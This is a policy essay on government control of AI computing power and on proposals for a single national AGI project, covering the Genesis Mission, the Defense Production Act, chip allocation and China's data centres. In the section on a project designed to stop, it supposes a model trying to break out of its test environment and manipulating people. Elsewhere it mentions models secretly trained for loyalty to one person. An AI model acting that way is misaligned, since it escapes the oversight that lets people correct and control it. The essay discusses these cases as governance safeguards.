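Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a worldwide dataset of AI supercomputers. In 2025 it estimated that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the dataset, up from 40% in 2019, and that about three-quarters of the total was in the United States. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI chips, so these shares are approximate.

AI companies often train their models on chips that other companies own. Google and Meta run their own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Some of these suppliers also sell competing models. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. When chips are scarce, Nvidia has a large say in who gets them first.

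Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is about $2 billion a day. The total covers land, buildings and power equipment as well as chips, in every country where the companies operate. Some of the spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses, has little to do with AI.

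The federal government's main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, is much smaller. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help. It is unclear how many years the $5 billion covers or how much of it is new money, and a good part will pay for research rather than chips. Even if the agencies spent all of it on compute in one year, the four companies would spend as much in less than three days.

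### The Genesis Mission

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission's organisation is much closer to that of a lead agency.

The Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, is responsible for carrying out the mission inside his department. He sets priorities there and must combine the department's computers, data and models in one secure platform. He controls the department's 17 national laboratories through their budgets and through contracts with the universities and companies that run nearly all of them. Darío Gil, his under secretary for science, directs the mission day to day.

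The order gives "general leadership" to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House committee. He can issue guidance and look for duplicated work, but the agencies keep their own budgets. For example, Gil can pay an Energy Department laboratory to prepare its data and hold the laboratory to a deadline, but to get data from the National Institutes of Health, he has to persuade its officials or ask Kratsios to help.

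Gil also depends on Congress for money. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft in November recommended no more than about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Gil told FedScoop that a lack of money was keeping the mission from having the effect it should.

A lead agency that cannot get new money may take it from its other programmes. Gil disputed reports that his office was doing this with research funds, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Physicists and chemists who rely on the same department have reason to worry, because moving money within one department is usually easier than persuading another to contribute.

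By late 2026 the mission had produced many projects and some shared tools. Researchers submitted more than 5,000 proposals. The department had chosen 297 projects after a last round of awards in October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). They include work on energy, health, space and national security. As under OSRD's wartime contracts, the teams usually own their inventions and the government can use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

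At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that once enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project, researchers connected a Google system called AlphaEvolve to Frontier, one of the department's supercomputers. AlphaEvolve generates many versions of a program, and the researchers test which ones run faster or use less energy. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist there, said in MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* that jobs that could have taken months or even years took days. This is one team's account of its own early work, and experts still have to check the code before anyone relies on it.

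Teams have also prepared hundreds of datasets for use with AI. In October the department released a free package of instructions that help AI coding tools with scientific work, including safety checks on code. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) calls the package the first set of resources from two of the mission's supporting programmes.

These are reasonable results for one year, but it will be hard to tell whether the mission has succeeded. Its goal is to double, within a decade, the productivity and impact of American research, on which the country spends about $1 trillion a year. There is no agreed way to measure that. MeriTalk reported that Gil and two laboratory directors avoided choosing a single achievement by which to judge the mission, which Apollo's managers could not have done.

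The mission has little control over private compute. About 70 organisations had joined its consortium by November, and they decide what to contribute. Some of the department's new supercomputers are joint ventures. In October 2025 the department announced a $1 billion partnership with the chip company AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge. An official told Reuters that the department would host the machines, the companies would supply the equipment and capital, and both would share the computing power. This arrangement may get a laboratory its chips sooner than an ordinary purchase would, but the government cannot use the whole machine whenever it likes.

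### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act is the government's strongest legal tool for steering private compute. It lets the government issue priority ratings and allocate scarce products among users. Both powers also cover services, so an agency could probably place a priority order for time on a cloud company's computers.

The president has delegated these powers by type of product. The commerce secretary holds them for chips and most industrial goods, and the energy secretary for energy supplies. The Defense Department and some other agencies can put ratings on their own orders for approved programmes. These programmes must serve national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure.

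Controlling how a product reaches civilian buyers is harder. The president must first find that the product is scarce, that national defence needs it, and that the government could not meet that need without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Presidents have rarely done this. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocations power to keep masks and gloves in the country. In June 2026 Representative Warren Davidson proposed limiting control over civilian distribution to one year, in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

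The Act no longer allows the government to seize property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. A director could use the Act to have the government's orders for new chips filled first, but not to take over a data centre that Microsoft had already built. The Act binds Nvidia, an American customer of TSMC, but not TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

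The remaining powers are also temporary. September's stopgap spending law extended them only to 11 December 2026, according to its text on GovInfo. At the end of November, Congress had not agreed on what would follow. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another stopgap as inevitable, and the White House suggested one lasting until 31 March. The new stopgap could also extend the Act, as the last one did, but Congress has let the Act lapse before. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included all the fighting in the Gulf War, and again from October to November 2025.

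A few parts of the Act are permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). One protects a company from being sued for breaking a contract in order to obey the government, but this is of little use to a director who can no longer issue the orders.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act in a different way, to make Anthropic let the military use its models on terms the company had refused. He instead declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, so the courts never had to decide whether the Act could force a company to change the terms on which it supplies an AI model.

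### Exports, permits and purchases

The Commerce Department also controls chip exports, so it can keep chips from foreign buyers, but it cannot choose which American buyers get them. In 2025 senators proposed requiring chip companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China, but Congress left the proposal out of that year's final defence law. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. So the administration was using export controls to raise money as well as to protect the American lead.

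A company with enough chips may still lack a site with enough electricity to run them. The Energy Department can lease land at its own sites, and in July 2025 it chose four of them for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge and Idaho National Laboratory. That month Trump also ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres. However, most data centres stand on private land. Local governments decide what companies may build there, utilities connect the buildings to the grid, and state commissions regulate most utilities. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, regulates transmission between states. The energy secretary can order a power plant to keep running in an emergency, but has no authority to make a county approve a building.

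Purchasing is the easiest tool, because every agency already has the authority to buy computing services with its own budget. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For companies spending tens of billions of dollars a year, the prestige and access to officials that come with such contracts are more useful than the money.

| Tool | Who holds it | What it can do | Main limit |
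|---|---|---|---|
| Priority ratings | Commerce for chips; Defense and others for their own approved orders | Move an order to the front of the queue | The order must serve national defence |
| Allocations | Commerce for chips; Energy for energy supplies | Divide scarce supplies among users | Hard to justify for civilian markets |
| Export controls | Commerce | Keep chips from foreign buyers | Cannot choose among American buyers |
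| Federal land and permits | Energy, Defense, Interior and other agencies | Speed up construction | Most sites are private |
| Power connections | Utilities, state commissions and the federal energy regulator | Decide when a data centre can run | Many separate decisions |
| Purchasing | Each agency | Buy or rent compute | The agency's budget |

Jay Clayton controls his own agency's purchases but holds none of these other powers. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has the most useful ones. Trump could tell Lutnick to follow Clayton's advice, or probably delegate some of the Defense Production Act's powers to Clayton, who is a Senate-confirmed official. But Clayton would then need staff who understand chip orders and data centres, and most of the government's experts on the chip industry work for Lutnick.

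### Dividing 100,000 chips

It matters whether the government ranks orders or divides the supply. Suppose a chip company can deliver 100,000 chips this quarter, but three agencies and two AI companies together want 180,000.

The government first ranks the orders. Defense's order has the top rating, Energy's and Commerce's have an ordinary rating, and those from Firm A and Firm B have none. The three agencies get all the chips they ordered, which leaves 20,000. Firm A ordered before Firm B, so it gets all of these and Firm B gets none.

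Firm A then wins a contract to build a military model. Under the current rules, a contractor passes its customer's rating on to its own suppliers, so Firm A can now order 50,000 chips with Defense's top rating. Only 20,000 remain for Energy and Commerce. When orders have equal ratings, the one with the earlier required delivery date goes first. Energy asked for an earlier date, so it gets the remaining chips.

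Finally, the government drops the ratings and gives each buyer a fixed share.

| Buyer | Chips wanted | Ranked orders | Ranked, after Firm A's military contract | Fixed allotments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Energy | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Commerce | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Firm A | 60,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Firm B | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
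| Total | 180,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Under ranked orders, Defense loses nothing by lending its rating to Firm A. Energy will soon ask for a top rating too, and everybody will ask for early delivery. With a fixed allotment, Defense can give Firm A more chips for the military model only by giving up some of its own 20,000. This is how the Controlled Materials Plan made wartime agencies question their contractors' claims.

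Somebody still has to decide the shares, which would be harder for chips than it was for steel. An official could work out how much steel a cargo ship needed, but nobody can say as confidently how many chips a better model needs, because a new training method might halve the number. Fixed shares would also stop Firm B from buying more chips if it found such a method. The government could reduce this problem by letting buyers trade their shares, but the richest companies might then end up with most of them.

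Unlike steel, chips can serve several users in turn. If Energy needs 40,000 chips for only half the quarter, a cloud company could supply them and rent them to someone else for the other half. A director might therefore do better to allot computing time than new chips. That would also cover chips already installed in data centres, while allotting new chips affects only each quarter's additions.

### How large could a government training run be?

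In a July 2025 article for Epoch AI, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that the US government could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027 if it brought together most of the country's AI compute. That was about 500 times as many calculations as the largest training run when they wrote, and 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's.

They reached this figure in two ways. One began with money. At the height of Apollo, NASA received about 0.8% of the country's economic output, which would be about $244 billion a year in 2025. They assumed that the government would spend this much every year for three years. Of each dollar, 80 cents would buy hardware, and each dollar of hardware would provide 2.2 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second, improving by 30% a year. The chips would then run for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, using a less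 precise kind of arithmetic that doubles the number of calculations. The result is

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The other method projected Nvidia's American sales and assumed that one project would get most of the chips. That gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip of the time, and about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations.

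That many chips in one place would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. Berg and Ho thought the government could manage this. Companies were already planning to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027, and the project could use the Defense Production Act to get its orders filled first. Berg and Ho also suggested that the Act would let the government requisition electricity from nearby plants, but this seems to be a mistake, since the Act's requisition authority expired in 1953. Without it, the project would have to buy the electricity, use priority orders or get a new law.

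Berg and Ho asked what was physically possible, so they assumed plenty of money and political support. They did not account for chip prices rising once the government started buying. They acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, and that engineers need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one. A 100-day run would have to start by late September 2027 to finish that year. With no such project under way in early December 2026, that schedule now looks unrealistic.

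Money has become less of an obstacle than it seemed. The four technology companies planned to spend about three times $244 billion in 2026, though not all on AI or in the United States. A government project could therefore add more computing power by combining the companies' existing chips than by spending more. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone could give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even if nobody built power plants any faster. But the companies already use those chips to answer customers' questions and train other models, and much of that work would have to stop.

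### China's commission and its empty data centres

China's government has more formal control over compute than the American government does. In 2023 the Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to set national priorities, and the reorganised science ministry does the commission's staff work. Several bodies below the commission share responsibility for compute. The National Development and Reform Commission plans large projects, the industry ministry sets technical standards, and the National Data Administration, also created in 2023, works on data and computing networks.

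Local governments and companies do most of the building in China. Under a plan called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which began in 2022, the central government chose eight regions as computing hubs. It wanted more data centres in the west, where land and electricity are cheap, to serve the crowded east. Local officials offered land and subsidies, partly because a new data centre counted as investment and could help their careers. Companies also have their own plans, and in February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

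This left a lot of capacity unused. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were idle. Reuters reported in July that many data centres were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity, and that local authorities or companies had cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. These estimates are rough because they come from industry sources and local reports, but Chinese officials were worried enough to act.

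Several mistakes had contributed. Some investors had little experience of AI and expected to rent chips to companies training new models. After DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, many of those customers decided to use existing models instead. People using a model often need quick responses, which are difficult to deliver from a remote western province. Some centres also had chips poorly suited to the work.

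In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. By then the central government had begun to review the data centres. It required new projects to show that they had a power supply and would use enough of their capacity, and stopped local governments from taking part in small ones. The industry ministry was also working with the three state telecoms companies on a network to sell spare computing power across the country, which officials hoped to connect by 2028. But data centres use different chips and software, so a program written for Nvidia's chips may not run on Huawei's.

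The case shows that a central commission can do little about duplication if local officials gain more from building than from finding customers. China also missed the benefit of parallel paths because many provinces were making the same bet. Competition among companies worked better. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had bought its own Nvidia chips, and no ministry had picked it to lead the country's AI research.

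Beijing can still use its money to influence which chips people buy. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. This gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers, as early semiconductor companies once had in the American armed services. It also makes AI developers in those data centres use chips that many would not have chosen. Private companies such as Alibaba have more freedom to resist because they have their own money and data centres.

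## Should frontier AI development be gathered into one government project?

Even if a government decided who got computing power, several companies might still build models with it. Some people want to go further and gather the leading companies' researchers, chips and models into one government-controlled project. That would centralise the work itself, whereas the Super Intelligence Force only coordinates agencies. The usual goal of such a project is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental task.

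Combining AI development into a single project and putting it under state ownership are separate choices. The government could buy every AI company and let them keep competing, or it could leave them in private hands and have them merge their research under a defence contract.

### The case for one project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put the idea first among its ten key recommendations. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings. Both steps would work just as well with several competing contractors. The recommendation included nothing about merging companies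 or making the models safe. A year later the commission urged Congress to fund a quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case that June in "The Project", part IV of his long online essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers in a secure location. He expected AI companies, cloud providers and the government to form a joint venture, with a relationship like the one between Boeing and the Pentagon. The companies would join more or less voluntarily.

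Aschenbrenner argued that startups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that their chief executives should not command what might become the most powerful weapon in the world. He also argued that competition would discourage startups from slowing down when a model looked dangerous. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) went further on security, claiming that Chinese agents had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, though outsiders can hardly check this.

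### What would the government add?

Levin and Maas (2020) argued in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that extra money speeds up research only once scientists have divided a problem into parts that many teams can work on at once. Even if the United States had spent 40% of its economic output on nuclear weapons in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to build. By 1942, physicists could list the tasks required, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives.

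In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI had probably not reached that stage, partly because no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year. They estimated that a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would cost about $80 billion a year, which they thought was beyond private companies. The four largest technology companies planned to spend about nine times that in 2026, so companies have already started the sprint. The government would mainly help them do things they cannot easily do separately, such as pooling their chips, sharing their methods and stopping together.

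*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AI with electricity. Every army depends on electricity, but private companies developed and spread it, and governments were content to buy it. The comparison is weaker for security, because a spy could steal an AI model by copying its files, which isn't possible with a power station.

### Racing at home

Suppose the best American company is 12 months ahead of the best Chinese one, but only 2 months ahead of its nearest American rival. The leader then finds a safety problem that will take 6 months to fix. If it pauses alone, the rival overtakes it after 2 months. A single project could pause for 6 months and still be 6 months ahead of China.

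The most thorough discussion of the question is Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024). Hadshar and Davidson accept that merging the companies would reduce this kind of racing, but they doubt it would do so by much. Teams inside one project can race each other too. Competing companies also have reasons to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research, and customers may prefer a safer product if they can tell which is safer.

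A law could also require every American company to stop when one of them found a serious problem, which would give them the same 6 months without a merger. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow if the situation were changing every week. Hadshar and Davidson admit that good regulation is hard, but a government too slow to regulate four companies might also be too slow to run one project.

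### Racing with China

Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time for safety work later. But Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to bring more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas, and China might respond by merging its own efforts. In the example, if the merger slows the American project by 4 months and China's response speeds China up by 4, the American lead shrinks from 12 months to 4, and the project can't spend 6 months on the fix without falling behind. Pausing might also be politically harder, because Congress would have paid for a race.

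China might also try to stop the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a country has reason to fear a rival's bid for AI dominance, because the rival could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate everyone else. They expect threatened countries to sabotage such a project, starting with secret cyberattacks on training runs and perhaps ending with strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it could keep the peace if countries make their threats clear, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

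Their historical example is only partly reassuring. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Countries may be just as reluctant to bomb a data centre, but cyberattacks are cheaper and easier to deny.

Private data centres are targets too, so leaving AI to companies would not remove the danger. But a national project with a declared aim of beating China would probably look more threatening, and concentrating the work at fewer sites would make it easier to attack. The policy also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's, because he wants to hide the project from foreign spies, while Hendrycks and colleagues need rivals to see enough of it to know when they are safe.

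### Stolen models

A thief who copies a model's weights has the model, and its owner cannot take it back. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights to a thief in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.49

One project with the same defences would have a 20% chance. It could also use the government's own security, including vetted staff and guarded buildings.

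On the other hand, spies would try harder to break into a single project if it were the only target. If this raised its risk of theft to 50%, the merger would not have reduced the overall risk. The government could instead help protect all three companies. Cutting each one's risk to 7% would lower the chance of at least one theft to about 20%, the same as for a single project with ordinary defences.

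Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to keep models away from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skills and motive to keep trying to steal them. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. They acknowledge that they could be wrong about how well the government can protect several companies, and that possibility seems the best reason to take a single project seriously.

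### Safety work

One project could give every safety researcher access to the best models and set a single standard for when to stop. A company that sets a strict standard has to worry about rivals with looser ones. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has let it lower some of its safeguards if a less careful company is getting ahead.

The theft calculation also applies to accidents. A government that funds parallel paths needs only one to succeed, but if several companies build dangerous systems, a failure at any of them may cause a disaster. Fewer projects would mean fewer chances of such a failure. The benefit is smaller if the companies all use similar methods, because a flaw in one model is probably in the others too.

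Much depends on what the project's leaders want. The Manhattan Project went ahead with its first test although some of its scientists had worried about a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. The project began because people feared a German bomb, and several of its scientists later thought they had overestimated German progress. The leaders of a single AI project could overestimate China's progress in the same way, with no American competitor to show that a slower approach was possible. Even Aschenbrenner is not confident that the government would be competent, though he thinks the alternative is worse.

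### A few people in charge

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have the most capable models, close ties to the president and no American competitor. Fewer outsiders would know enough to notice if someone had secretly trained a model to be loyal to one person. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker tools.

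Aschenbrenner replies that private development also concentrates power, in the hands of people nobody elected. He points out that the armed forces could already overthrow the government, but a system of laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders prevents this. He would put AI under the same system and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials.

But his argument about private companies also applies to the government. He says a chief executive could seize power without employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. If AI also did the work of soldiers and officials, fewer people could refuse an illegal order. Congress and the courts would still exist, but they would depend on the project for information, much as Groves's committee depended on him.

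The danger might extend beyond one country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government if AI improved quickly enough.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to training and safety-testing a basic model, which many companies could then adapt and sell. This would spread the benefits, but the project could later exceed that limit if nobody was strong enough to enforce it. Competition protects access to models more reliably than a promised limit does, because a company that stops selling its models loses money to its competitors. Competition is less reliable if one company pulls far ahead, which could happen without any government project.

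*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates a US national project as carrying a high risk of losing control of AI, of war and of lasting authoritarian rule, but a low risk of misuse by terrorists and others. It rates the present light regulation as carrying a high risk of losing control and of misuse, and a medium risk of war and of lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Both researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI, and they consider both options unacceptable. By these ratings, the main effect of choosing a national project over light regulation would be to reduce the risk of misuse but increase the risk of war and lasting authoritarian rule.

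### A project designed to stop

Even people who oppose a single project may want to know how to make one safer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features, drawing partly on expert interviews. The most important is a board of civilian technical experts with legal power from Congress to decide whether the project can train or use a model.

Suppose an engineer sees a model trying to break out of its test environment during training. She tells a designated colleague, who can stop the run without asking anyone else. The colleague has had no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the engineer sends a written explanation to separate audit and risk-monitoring teams. If they think the danger is credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The board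 then decides whether to extend the pause. Before training resumes, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is safe.

The president could also order an immediate stop. Even if nothing went wrong, the team would need approval from a supermajority of the board before training a model, after the main stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and each time it gave the model access to something new. These required approvals follow the strict screening rule from economic theory.

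The other features deal with foreign countries and with AI that does research. A separate office would follow Chinese progress, so that the people building AGI could not exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. A national laboratory would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. The project would limit how much AI could speed up the research, because if research went 30 times faster, supervisors might need at least 30 times as many hours to check it.

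Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government has already decided to centralise the work. She takes no position on whether it should. She suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the government keep enough chips from companies to prevent rival training runs, but notes that lawyers dispute this. She also assumes that Congress would give the board binding powers and that the country has enough independent experts to fill it. The concentration of power is not her main subject, although she wants a plan for dealing with an attempted coup from inside the project.

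She accepts that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's, so obeying the rules would delay AGI. That delay is hard to reconcile with the commission's reason for wanting a project, which was to reach AGI first. A president in a hurry would be tempted to replace the board, as the White House replaced the director of CAISI. A board with fixed terms would be safer, but it would still depend on the president to obey its decisions.

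### Shares and conditions

The government can gradually take more control of AI companies through many separate measures, without merging or owning them. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke called this "soft nationalisation" in a 2024 report for the research group Convergence Analysis. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists subsidies, government contracts, export controls, access to compute and small shareholdings as such measures, and thinks that by this definition nationalisation has begun.

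An agency could make access to federal land or classified contracts depend on a company improving its security or accepting outside testing. This works only if the company wants what the government offers. The government also has to be consistent, because one department may offer a contract while another threatens to ban the company.

Government shareholdings attracted the most attention in 2026. OpenAI suggested giving the federal government 5% of the company, according to a Financial Times report cited in Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*, and other big AI companies might do the same. The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 5% would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 4% annually, each person would get about $5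 a year. A 5% stake would also give the government little control over the company.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger public share, through a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, paid in stock. The government would use its voting shares and equal representation on their boards to block harmful decisions. With half the seats, it could stop a company from releasing a model but might struggle to make the company do anything else.

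Critics say that a government that owns shares in a company has a reason to protect it. The publisher Steve Forbes objected that public ownership would confuse the government's roles as regulator and participant. The Blaze's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026), an opinion column, predicted that officials would justify every subsidy and bailout as protecting the public's investment. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. Non-voting shares held by an independent fund would reduce this conflict but give the public no say in safety.

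Most of these measures would leave several companies racing each other:

| Arrangement | Who trains the most capable models | What the government controls | Rivalry at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on contracts, land or exports | Several companies | Whatever the conditions cover | Continues |
| Small non-voting shareholding | Several companies | Almost nothing | Continues |
| Half the votes and board seats | Several companies | A veto at each company | Continues unless the government restrains it |
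| Joint venture | One consortium | Money, security and contract terms | Only between teams |
| Shared training, separate sales | One training body | Training and safety tests | Continues in products |
| International body | One body for several countries | A share of the votes | Ends for members that join fully |

### Sharing a project with allies

A consortium of companies would suit the government if it wanted one project but had too few AI experts to run it. The Manhattan Project used DuPont and Union Carbide in a similar way, but those companies were not commercial rivals in atomic weapons. AI companies would be giving their most valuable secrets to their main competitors, so they would probably want a share of the profits and a clear exit date.

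Aschenbrenner also wants to include allies such as Britain, which has Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea, which are part of the chip supply chain. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it without each other's consent. That precedent is discouraging for an ally, because in 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain.

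Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites, gave its members firmer rights. The United States and mostly allied countries created it in 1964, and each member's votes depended on its investment. Comsat, a private American company created under an act of Congress, began with about 61% of the votes and managed the satellites, but important decisions needed some support from other members. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40% of the votes.

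Forethought has discussed an "Intelsat model" that would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a scientific experiment. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), offered as work in progress, develops a preferred version. The United States could keep most control at first, while its allies would have votes, access and a reason not to start their own projects. Their votes might also make it harder for an American president to misuse the system. But a very capable AI, unlike an Intelsat satellite, might help its manager overthrow the other members, so they would need some physical control over the chips or weights as well as votes.

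CERN, the European physics laboratory, is less suitable for building frontier models. Each member country has one vote on its council, and its founding treaty bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. Those rules suit particle physics, but publishing the weights of a dangerous model would defeat one of the main purposes of a single project. A CERN-like body could do safety research that every country wants to share, such as ways to detect deception in models. It would also cost much less. CERN's largest machine took about ten years to build at an average of $475 million a year, according to Levin and Maas.

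China is not an obvious founding member in either model. An alliance without China would still face the danger of racing and sabotage, but admitting China would mean sharing the technology with the country the American commission most wanted to beat.

### What governments and companies said in 2026

By early December 2026, no government had announced a project to merge its leading AI companies. Trump was more interested in ownership, and said in June that he wanted to make the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Adam Thierer objected in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control. From the left, Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wanted the government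 to seize the companies.

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Sam Altman said he had long thought AGI might be better as a government project, but that this did not look very likely on the current path. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* also quotes Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, who warned that AI companies would bring nationalisation on themselves if they destroyed office jobs while refusing to help the military.

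By September some company leaders were asking for slower AI development instead of a single project. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate with other countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, but Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

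Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models after safety incidents, according to the Associated Press. Google announced a new frontier model within a week. A company can pause its models on its own, but its competitors may continue developing theirs.

AI companies that agreed to hold back their products might break antitrust law, which usually bars such agreements between competitors. The Defense Production Act may offer a way round this. A permanent provision lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims, provided the attorney general first finds that no agreement less harmful to competition would do. Companies could use such an agreement to set common thresholds for stopping, while keeping their own models and researchers. Nobody has tested whether slowing down AI would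 count as national defence, and the agreement would not bind a company that refused to sign.
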